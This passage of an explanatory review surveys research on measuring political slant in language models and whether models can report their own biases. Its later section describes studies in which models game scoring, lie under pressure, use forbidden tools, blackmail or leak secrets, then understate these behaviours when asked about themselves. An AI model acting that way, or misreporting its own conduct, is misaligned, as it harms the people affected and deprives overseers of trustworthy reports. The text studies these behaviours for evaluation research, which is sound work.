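The papers a model is tested on may also be in its training data. Many of the findings in EconCausal are famous, and a model that has memorised a paper's result can give the right answer whatever its slant. This could hide a slant, or create the appearance of one if models memorise papers that favour intervention more easily because those papers get more attention. Lee and colleagues did not separate memory from reasoning, but they name doing so as a next step.

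Gürdal and Torul tested for memorisation by comparing models' errors on propositions from before and after their training data ended. They chose two models whose training data ended years before the panel's latest votes. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale just after that date, as it would if the model had relied on memorised material. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change detectably.

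Economists who use models for forecasting call a related problem lookahead bias: a forecast meant to use only information from before a certain date also draws on what happened later. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company that announces a loan. The training data may contain both the announcement and later articles about the jump in the company's share price, so the model can "predict" the jump from memory.

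In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall US unemployment and inflation for individual quarters fairly accurately back to the Second World War. It did worse on economic growth, where it blended the first published figures with later revisions. They also found some evidence that figures from later quarters affected its estimates for earlier ones, even when they told it to ignore the later figures.

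In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a simple test of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore what it knows from after a given date. In one prompt, they tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it the latest interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and ask it to forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year later. They also tell it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. They then change the current date to one far in the future, leaving the economic figures and the 2002 limit the same. A model that followed the instruction would give the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

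In one example, a model called Kimi K2 forecast a rate of 5.0 per cent for May 2006, which was exactly right. It explained the forecast with rules of thumb from the 1990s and mentioned no later knowledge. A reader can't tell from one such answer whether the model worked the figure out or remembered it.

Lookahead bias can make a model look noticeably better than it is. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained only on text from before each test year with versions also trained on later text. Both kinds of model scored news headlines, and the researchers calculated what an investor would have earned by trading on the scores. For one model, the return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) without later text and 33.0 with it, about a sixth higher.

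The surest way to keep a model from looking up the answers is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the government published the official figures. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, did about as well overall as the median forecast of professional economists. When the researchers let a model continue for five days after publication, its estimates quickly settled on the official figure, which shows that a test on past data can easily end up measuring whether a model can find the published answer.

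### Measuring slant by forecasting errors

Forecasts could also provide an answer key that doesn't depend on journals or panels. One proposal is to infer a model's political bias from its errors on questions that events have since settled:

error = political charge of the question × bias of the forecaster

The charge is close to zero for a question such as whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow, and large for one such as whether inflation will rise under President Trump, on which left-wing and right-wing forecasters tend to disagree. Suppose we give a charge of +1 to outcomes that would please Democrats and −1 to those that would please Republicans. A model with a bias of 0.1 would then overestimate the probability of the first kind by 10 percentage points on average, and underestimate that of the second by the same amount.

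A single error is weak evidence of bias, because a good forecaster will often be wrong about a 70 per cent chance. Over many questions, luck averages out, leaving the bias. With enough forecasters and questions, a statistical method called matrix factorisation can estimate each question's political charge and each forecaster's bias together, so nobody has to decide the charges in advance. Researchers could then subtract a forecaster's expected bias from forecasts on unresolved questions.

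Forecasting is appealing because both sides of a dispute can make predictions and wait for the results, so neither side decides which answers are correct. It also suits a study of self-knowledge, since researchers could ask a model beforehand which way its errors will lean and compare its reply with the result.

One objection to this method is that people with a stake in the result could favour questions that suit their side. A supporter might reply that biases on different issues tend to go together, so leaving out one issue won't hide a bias, but that gives partisans a reason to influence the whole set. Deciding what happened can also be political. If the official inflation figure settles the question, a forecaster who expects the government both to cause inflation and to manipulate the statistics may predict a moderate number, because the two beliefs partly cancel out. Events are also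 not independent, so a single surprise, such as a war that raises energy prices, can make one side look biased on dozens of questions at once.

The method has a more basic limit on questions like the effect of the 2009 stimulus, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the 2024 US election. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok each forecast economic and social outcomes for 2025, first assuming Kamala Harris had won and then assuming Donald Trump had won. All three predicted better outcomes under Harris. GPT-4o put GDP per person $388 higher under her, and Grok put it $802 higher.

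Trump won, so researchers can check only the forecasts for his presidency. Even if those were perfect, the forecasts for a Harris presidency could be far too high or too low, so the $388 and $802 figures could still be slanted.

The same is true of the stimulus, since no future data release will show how the economy would have done without it. Researchers could assume that a model that forecasts without political bias also judges past policies without it, but forecasts alone can't confirm this. Like the two economists in Taylor's example, two AI models could fit the output data equally well and still disagree completely about what stimulus does.

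## Measuring slant when there is no answer key

Researchers can test whether a model is slanted on the 2009 stimulus without knowing what the stimulus achieved. They can give the model two tasks that differ only in political direction and compare the results. If it writes a detailed case for the stimulus and a thin case against it, the difference is evidence of a slant.

This works only if the two tasks are alike. If one side has much better evidence, for instance, even a fair model will write unequal cases.

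### Paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 paired prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in political direction. They cover 150 topics in US politics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. One of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the two answers are similarly helpful, with comparable depth, engagement and evidence
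- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments or uncertainty
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request

In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of answers. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

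The ranking compares instructions as well as models. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts.

Later Claude models scored about the same. Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Sonnet 5 that June, put the new model within roughly a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three were more even-handed when they reasoned before answering, whereas the 2025 tests had found no significant benefit from reasoning first.

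An even-handedness score doesn't show the direction of any lean. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader compares a pair of responses and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the last option a probability of at least a half. A model that scores 95 per cent fails on about 68 pairs. Its score would be the same whether those pairs were split equally between left and right, leaving no overall lean on this test, or all favoured the left.

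The cut-off can also hide a small lean in every answer. Suppose the grader gives each pair a 60 per cent probability of "similarly helpful", 35 per cent of "the left-leaning answer is better", and 5 per cent of "the right-leaning answer is better". The model would still score a perfect 100. Researchers could detect the lean by subtracting the right-hand probability from the left-hand one and averaging over all pairs, which here gives a 30-point lean to the left.

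The choice of grader matters too, since Sonnet 4.5 was marking its own answers along with its competitors'. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent agreement.

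An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements between the two graders, Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failing. Even where the graders agreed, they may have shared a slant, because language models tend to answer divisive questions the same way.

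The test's main limitation is that most of its prompts ask for one side's case. A model might write equally good essays for and against the stimulus. But if a user asks what the stimulus achieved, the same model might begin with the jobs it saved and barely mention the critics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts such selective emphasis as bias even when every fact is correct. Paired prompts can miss it because they tell the model which side to emphasise.

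### Reversing the result of a study

Researchers can match two tasks more closely by showing a reader the same study with opposite results. The design goes back to Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students, the before-and-after study found a deterrent effect and the neighbouring-states study found the opposite. For the others, the experimenters swapped the results.

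Students generally rated the study that supported their own view as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. Differences in method couldn't explain this, because each method supported each side equally often. After reading both studies, supporters and opponents also reported that their views had moved further apart.

The same design would suit a model well. Researchers could write a realistic study comparing the 50 states' spending and employment after 2009, with one version reporting a multiplier of 1.6 and another reporting 0.4. In separate conversations, they would ask the model how likely it is that the study's methods are sound. A model that starts each conversation without memory of the last can rate both versions independently, whereas a person would remember the first when reading the second. The study has to be invented, since a model may recognise a famous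 paper and detect that its result has changed.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 that had changed people's reasons for wanting to reach a conclusion without reversing any findings. In one, participants read about an energy law, and the experimenters told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which pushed them towards their party's position.

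The models did not react as people had. Across the conditions of each experiment, the strongest correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.53, and most were much weaker. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse them in all four experiments.

The experiments provide little evidence that models read studies fairly. A reminder about party loyalty may have no effect on a model that has no party, and the experiments couldn't show whether a model rates a study lower because of its result. They did show that the models were less consistent than people. In one experiment, people's average support for a policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments for and against it (a correlation of 0.90), but the highest correlation for any model was 0.66.

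### When unequal ratings are fair

Someone who rates a surprising study lower than an expected one may be reasoning well, because an unexpected result is some evidence that the method was flawed. For example, if a kitchen scale shows that an egg weighs two kilos, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is broken.

Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the fiscal multiplier exceeds one, and then reads a description of a study on the question. Half of all studies are good and report the truth 90 per cent of the time. The other half are bad and report it 50 per cent of the time. The reader can't tell from the description which kind this study is.

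If the multiplier does exceed one, a good study will report this with a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't, a good study will wrongly report that it does with a probability of 0.1. The reader therefore expects a good study to report a multiplier above one with this probability:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A bad study will do so with a probability of 0.5. Since good and bad studies are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

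probability that a study reporting "above one" is good = 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%

probability that a study reporting "not above one" is good = 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

The reader rates identical methods very differently and has done nothing wrong. The size of the fair gap depends on how sure the reader was beforehand:

| Belief that the multiplier exceeds one | Rating if the study agrees | Rating if it disagrees | Fair gap (points) |
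|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 25.5 |
| 95% | 63.2% | 21.9% | 41.4 |

Researchers running a reversed-evidence test therefore need to measure the model's prior belief separately, in a conversation where it hasn't seen the study. If a model's prior belief is 80 per cent and it gives the two versions ratings of 75 and 30 per cent, the gap is 45 points, about 20 more than its belief can justify. Researchers also need to ask how reliable the model thinks good and bad studies are. If it thinks good studies report the truth only 70 per cent of the time, a prior belief of 80 per cent justifies a gap of only 12 points.

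The objection is weaker against the other 1979 result, that the two groups moved further apart. In the example, a study of unknown quality that reports a multiplier above one has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of that claim, and a study that reports the opposite has a ratio of 3 to 7. A reader who starts at 80 per cent and sees one of each should still be at 80 per cent afterwards. But if the reader uses the 80 per cent belief to mark the studies at 60 and 34 per cent, then uses those marks to decide how much each study should change the belief, the same belief is counted twice and rises to about 87 per cent. Researchers could test a model for this double counting by showing it two matched studies with opposite results and asking for its belief before and after.

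The test can detect slant in how a model reads new evidence but not in the beliefs it starts with, so a model can pass both checks and still be slanted. If its training data made it too confident that multipliers are large, it will be too critical of studies that find small ones, even if it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

### How the person asking changes the answer

All these tests assume that a model's lean doesn't change while researchers measure it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) challenge that assumption in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The researchers collected 30,990 answers from six models to questions from political quizzes and opinion surveys. Sometimes they added a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the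 following question."

Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan survey questions. For a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14 to 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. For a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85 to 93 per cent. On a finer measure of distance from each party's answers, the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

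Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume a left-leaning asker when nobody has described one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94 per cent of replies. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models also guessed which answer the asker wanted. They chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time when given no information about the asker, 87 per cent for a progressive and 19 per cent for a conservative.

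The evidence for a strong reaction to conservatives is convincing, but the explanation for the usual left lean is less so. A left-leaning model's guess about which answer the asker wants might just reflect its own lean. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved answers by 0.47. On the same scale, describing the asker as a student with civics homework made almost no difference, and describing them as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the right by only about 0.03. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to please academics, it should have shrunk much more when a retiree asked.

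The eightfold asymmetry may also arise because answers already close to the Democrats' have little room to move further left. And a model might treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but doubt it explains the whole effect.

### How wording changes the answer

People on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for the same thing, and a model may infer a user's politics from those words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call it ideological mimicry when a model shifts its stance towards the politics it detects in the conversation. They tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some questions came in two versions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and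 "illegal immigrants".

Changing the terms made seven open-weight models (those anyone can download) switch the side they supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs, and three closed models in 4.2 per cent. Switches were more common in multiple-choice answers than in free text. For the open-weight models, the rates were 24.0 and 9.8 per cent. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent.

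Loaded terms aren't exact synonyms, so some change in the answer may be reasonable. The problem is worse in another of the experiments, which built a political assumption into each question. One version might mention the pressure immigration puts on public services and the other its contribution to growth. Opposing versions moved answers apart by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. But immigration can both strain services and raise growth, so a model that agrees with both statements hasn't contradicted itself.

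Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of the user. Stated political ideology had a large effect, whereas race, gender, age and education had little. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points, and those of Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, by 1.48. Across the experiments with loaded terms and built-in assumptions, answers moved further to the liberal side (0.74 points) than to the conservative side (0.23), compared with answers to a neutral survey question. Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse when they varied the asker, so models are not consistently easier to push to the right.

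Instructions with no political content can have a large effect as well. The Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions with a limit of 30 words per answer, which left little room for a second side. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 per cent of the time. A replication got a similar figure under the same conditions, but the figure fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the Post's instructions on style.

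### Whether a model has one slant to recognise

Suppose a panel of economists estimates that the Recovery Act added 1.5 million jobs. A model answers 2.0 million to users who don't mention their politics, 2.1 million to progressives and 1.3 million to conservatives. If the model reports that it tends to overstate the effect, that report is correct for the first two groups and wrong for conservatives. The average answer over all users would depend on the share of users who were conservative.

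These figures are invented, but the research suggests that real models behave similarly, with a fairly stable lean when users don't reveal their politics and large adjustments when they do. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict both. When researchers ask a model about its slant, they therefore need to specify who would be asking the contested question and how it would be worded, then measure the model's behaviour under the same conditions. They should also vary who asks about the slant, since a sycophantic model may report a left-wing bias mainly because a conservative asked.

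The evidence for these adjustments comes mostly from models' opinions on policy. Neither group of researchers tested fiscal stimulus or asked models to assess conflicting studies, so a model might adjust its account of the evidence to the user more or less than it adjusts its opinions.

### Slant as users perceive it

Another approach is to let the public judge. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models, then asked 10,007 people in the United States to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant. This produced about 180,000 judgments. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

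Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, as we would expect from people's tendency to see the media as hostile to their own side. The Democrats' judgments are harder to dismiss, because they had no obvious reason to find a left-wing slant but still saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Across both parties, people perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

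Perceived slant is a good measure of whether users will trust a model, but a poorer measure of whether the model uses evidence fairly. Readers can notice a one-sided tone, but few will notice that a summary of the stimulus research leaves out Ramey. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant in them. A model could add those words without changing which studies it cites. Hall acknowledges that an answer can be accurate without seeming neutral, or the reverse.

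Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is a problem for tests that use a model as the grader, and it means models are probably also poor at predicting how readers will see their own answers.

### Whether some lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat a left-wing lean as a defect, because models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly progressive concerns, while developers' guidelines leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and tradition. Honesty means following the best evidence, which puts a model at odds with people who deny climate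 change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that removing the lean would make a model less harmless or less honest.

The argument is useful because it separates whether a model leans from whether the lean is a mistake. If developers deliberately teach a model to care about discrimination, its answers will reflect that value, and a political test may score them as biased. An even-handedness score can't show whether teaching the model that value was a good choice.

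But the claim that the lean is inevitable is too strong. People disagree about what counts as harm, and opponents of abortion, for example, regard it as a serious harm. Gaebler and colleagues moved models in either political direction by changing which answers they rewarded. The public also rated some companies' models as close to neutral. If those companies care about harm and honesty, then caring about them doesn't have to produce a strong lean. Expert opinion doesn't always favour the left either. Most economists are sceptical of rent control, which has more support on the left.

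The argument from honesty is weakest on contested questions, where there is no consensus to follow. Good evidence that vaccines work is no reason to prefer a fiscal multiplier of 1.7 to one of 0.9. But a slant can spread beyond the topics used in training, so a model that learns a justified preference on climate change could carry it over to fiscal policy without justification.

A model could recognise a lean even if its developers intended it. It could accurately describe its answers as giving more weight to unemployment than to debt, whether or not that is the right priority. People who disagree about whether the lean is correct can therefore use the same test to check the model's description of it.

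## Asking a model about itself, and the controls the answer must pass

Once researchers have measured a model's slant, they can ask the model about it and compare its answer with the measurement. An open-ended question gives them little to compare, because the model can answer without making a prediction they can check. A chatbot did this twice in exchanges that the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji recalls in Social Science Space's *Quick Insight Mahzarin Banaji on the Bias in the Machine* (2026). When she asked what its implicit biases were, it described its own social categories and left her to infer the biases. A month later, it answered the same question with 16 pages, writing that it was a machine with no bias but might reflect the biases of the humans whose data had gone into it.

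### Turning a self-description into a prediction

Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem by asking models for numbers. In one of their nine evaluations, a model answers multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and whenever it is right, the user insists that another option is correct. The researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. They also ask the model to estimate these rates, and compare its estimates with the measured rates.

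One of the other evaluations measures accuracy on the same questions, and another measures how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Others measure lying under pressure, the use of forbidden tools, and discrimination in decisions such as loans and hiring. Two put the model in the role of an airline's customer service agent and count how often it breaks company policy or hands the customer to a human. The last uses invented scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

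Blandfort and Pawar count twelve models, but Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are each counted twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The other six are small or medium-sized models.

The researchers score predictions by correlation and signed bias. Correlation shows whether a model's predictions are higher where its measured rates are higher. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that always gives the same prediction scores zero. Signed bias is the average of predicted minus measured rates, so a negative figure for a harmful behaviour means the model understates how often it behaves that way.

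Suppose a model gives in to the user on 20 per cent of law questions, 40 per cent of history questions and 60 per cent of physics questions. If it predicts 0, 20 and 40 per cent, its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the actual rates but a signed bias of −20 percentage points. Predicting 40 per cent for every subject would bring the signed bias to zero, but the predictions would show no correlation with the actual rates.

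The measured rates are uncertain too, because 20 questions per subject give only a rough figure. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given this uncertainty. They simulate repeated measurements, calculate how well two rounds would correlate, and take the square root. If two rounds would correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction that scores 0.4 reaches half of it. They exclude a model from an evaluation if two rounds would correlate at less than 0.5, or if its behaviour never varies.

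### What the models predicted

The table gives average correlations with a model's measured behaviour.

| Information provided | Who the question was about, or who answered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
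| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate model, acting as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (the researchers simply averaged it) | 0.53 |

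When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Seeing the exact questions helped, but a typical prediction still reached only about 27 per cent of its noise ceiling. A researcher would have done much better without asking the model, by assuming it would behave like the average of the others.

That last comparison doesn't show whether models have self-knowledge, because measured behaviour is better evidence than any guess. In the more important comparisons, every predictor gets the same information, and only the subject of the question or the predictor changes.

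### What each control rules out

The generic control is the same question asked about capable AI agents in general. If a model's answer about itself drew on self-knowledge, the generic answer should predict less well. Instead, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the uncertainty, asking about the model itself could have an advantage of at most about 0.03. A correct self-report is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than the generic answer.

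One objection is that a model might answer a question about AI agents by imagining what it would do itself, so the generic question would also draw on self-knowledge. In preliminary tests, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions so that "you" didn't appear before the final question. With the exact test questions shown, the correlation was 0.37 when the final question was about the model and 0.38 when it was about AI assistants in general.

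They also compared each model's answers with every other model's behaviour. If the answers came from self-knowledge, or from a model imagining itself, they should match that model's behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The 0.25 is a fairer comparison than the 0.35 in the table, which comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels out some of the individual models' errors, so a group can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does, even if each model predicts its own behaviour slightly better than any other single model does.

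To test whether models need a reminder of what they have done, the researchers showed them their own measured records. An outside analyst made better predictions from the same records. The analyst may just have been a more capable reader, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. Predictions correlated at 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. The records were useful, but models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

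A model might know its tendencies but avoid admitting them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked models how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, with and without the sensitive one, so that a model never had to admit to any particular behaviour. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero. Some other ways of making admission easier worked for individual models, but none worked generally. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

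All of these controls depend on models behaving differently from one another. If they all behaved alike, a model would have nothing individual to know, and a generic answer would be as good as a personal one. The researchers estimate how much of each model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour ÷ noise ceiling)²

If that correlation were 0.6 and the ceiling 0.9, the share would be 56 per cent. The share was only about 4 per cent for accuracy, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 97 per cent for breaking airline policy. The airline result is hard to interpret because models saw only the start of each conversation and had to forecast many further steps.

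Discrimination is a better test. The share was about 76 per cent, and the models saw everything relevant to each decision. They predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.26, the same as when they answered about AI agents in general.

After the researchers removed what other models' average behaviour could predict, models' predictions about themselves still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour, mainly in the evaluations of discrimination and of giving in to the user. This was the one small sign of something beyond general knowledge. It may be self-knowledge, or it could come from a good reading of the test questions that the other models' average doesn't capture.

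The study's main claims are fairly well protected against selective reporting because the researchers wrote down 13 predictions before scoring the final data. Nine held exactly, one held in part and three failed.

### The flattering shift

Asking about the model itself did consistently shift the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions made from a description of the situation were 15 percentage points lower on average when the question was about the model. When the predictions were made from the exact test questions, they were 9 points lower.

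The next table shows how many percentage points the predictions from a description were above or below the measured rates. Differences come from unrounded figures.

| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong answer for more points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 |
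| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Handing a customer to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Answering correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |

The first row shows why the difference alone can mislead. On average, models estimated almost correctly how often they would pick a wrong answer for more points, but greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general would. Like Ruth in the photograph example, they rated themselves better than their peers without understating their own failing. For forbidden tools, the difference is small, but models badly understated how often both they and AI agents in general would use them.

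The averages also leave out some models whose denials were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in any of the blackmail, leaking and death scenarios, and the researchers excluded them from that evaluation because their behaviour never varied. The errors in the table therefore come only from models that misbehaved at least sometimes, so they don't show the usual error across all models that say "never".

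"Flattering" describes most of the differences, but some better than others. Models predicted higher accuracy when the question was about themselves, so they don't simply give lower numbers for themselves. But one of the largest shifts was in predictions of handing customers to a human, which is often the responsible thing to do. Perhaps models treat it as a failure to do the job. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it needs confirmation more than their main findings do.

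### How the shift compares with the human blind spot

The human blind-spot score also compares a rating of oneself with a rating of others. Because the models are themselves capable AI agents, accurate answers about the model itself and about AI agents in general should match on average, as they should for the students who compared themselves with their classmates. Across all nine evaluations, the models' answers were 19 points too low about the model itself and 7 points too low about AI agents in general.

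People may miss their own bias partly because they look inward, find none and trust that result. Nothing in this study shows that models do the same. Their written answers suggest a simpler explanation: the two questions call for different kinds of answer. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and predicts a rate of zero, whereas a model asked about AI agents in general estimates a frequency. In the preliminary tests, 72 per cent of individual answers were exactly zero when the description addressed the model as "you" and the question was about its own behaviour. The share fell to 49 per cent when only the subject of the final question changed.

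Models also gave lower predictions when the wording made the behaviour sound worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for picking wrong answers fell from 75 per cent to zero when the instructions stated that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. In the early studies of people, researchers couldn't easily tell whether someone failed to see a bias or was unwilling to admit it. With models, researchers can keep the behaviour the same and change only how bad it sounds.

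Even if a model has no self-esteem, training that rewards it for refusing harmful requests could easily produce "I would not" as the usual reply to any question about harmful conduct. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites evidence that models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 give more socially desirable answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. A questionnaire about a model's own misconduct obviously suggests that it is being evaluated.

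The best evidence against a specifically self-serving motive comes from questions about named models. Blandfort and Pawar asked six models how often each of the six would use forbidden tools. Every model flatly denied that it or any of the others would, including competitors' products. Similarly, the Stanford students in the first blind-spot survey rated a parent about the same as themselves. In both cases, the favourable rating extended to particular others but shrank or disappeared when the question was about a general group.

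A model's blind-spot score could also be high because the model rates the comparison group harshly. Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025), in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, collected blind-spot ratings from both language models and people. Ratings of others were more negative when those people had less education, money or social status, and this pattern was significantly stronger in the models. The study also found that people were less alert to this bias in AI than in themselves, the reverse of the usual blind spot. If that extends to political slant, users may struggle to notice slant that a model fails to report.

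### Larger models and training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that more capable models know themselves better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation between self-report and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models of mid-2026 than for the smaller ones, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible. When frontier models did make better predictions, they usually also improved on the question about AI agents in general. We would expect this if they had learned more about AI assistants, so it isn't evidence that they had learned which tendencies were their own.

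Self-prediction can improve with training, but only narrowly. The researchers trained four open models on records of their own behaviour. The tendency they used, which differs a lot between models, was how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". For Gemma 4, the correlation between predicted and measured tendencies rose from 0.76 to about 0.95.

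The same training also changed how the models behaved. Gemma's behaviour changed little, so its new self-description remained accurate. Llama 3.3's behaviour changed about five times as much, and its new self-description partly matched how it had behaved before the training. Anyone who trains a model to report its slant would therefore need to measure the slant again afterwards.

A model's behaviour can also become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports about discrimination and its actual behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The researchers count only the remaining 0.29 as a gain specific to Gemma.

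In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but its self-reports about general tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation moving from 0.18 to 0.19. A slant is a tendency across many answers, so a model that can predict its next answer may still be unable to report how its answers lean overall.

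### Declared politics and actual answers

None of the nine evaluations tests how a model interprets contested evidence. Most count an event that is easy to identify, such as a forbidden action or a changed answer, and the flattering reply is easy to identify too. On a political question, the flattering reply is probably "I am balanced", which a model could say whichever way it leaned, so the results may not apply directly to political questions. Several other studies come closer to testing political and economic slant, but their controls are weaker.

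Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, asked ChatGPT to place itself on a political scale from 1 (left) to 11 (right), where 6 is the centre. Over 30 attempts it averaged 4.65, or slightly left of centre. It then answered 16 questions from the European Social Survey, a large survey in which people also give their own political position. The researchers compared ChatGPT's declared position with the position of people who had answered as it did:

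self-perception gap = declared position − position of people who give similar answers

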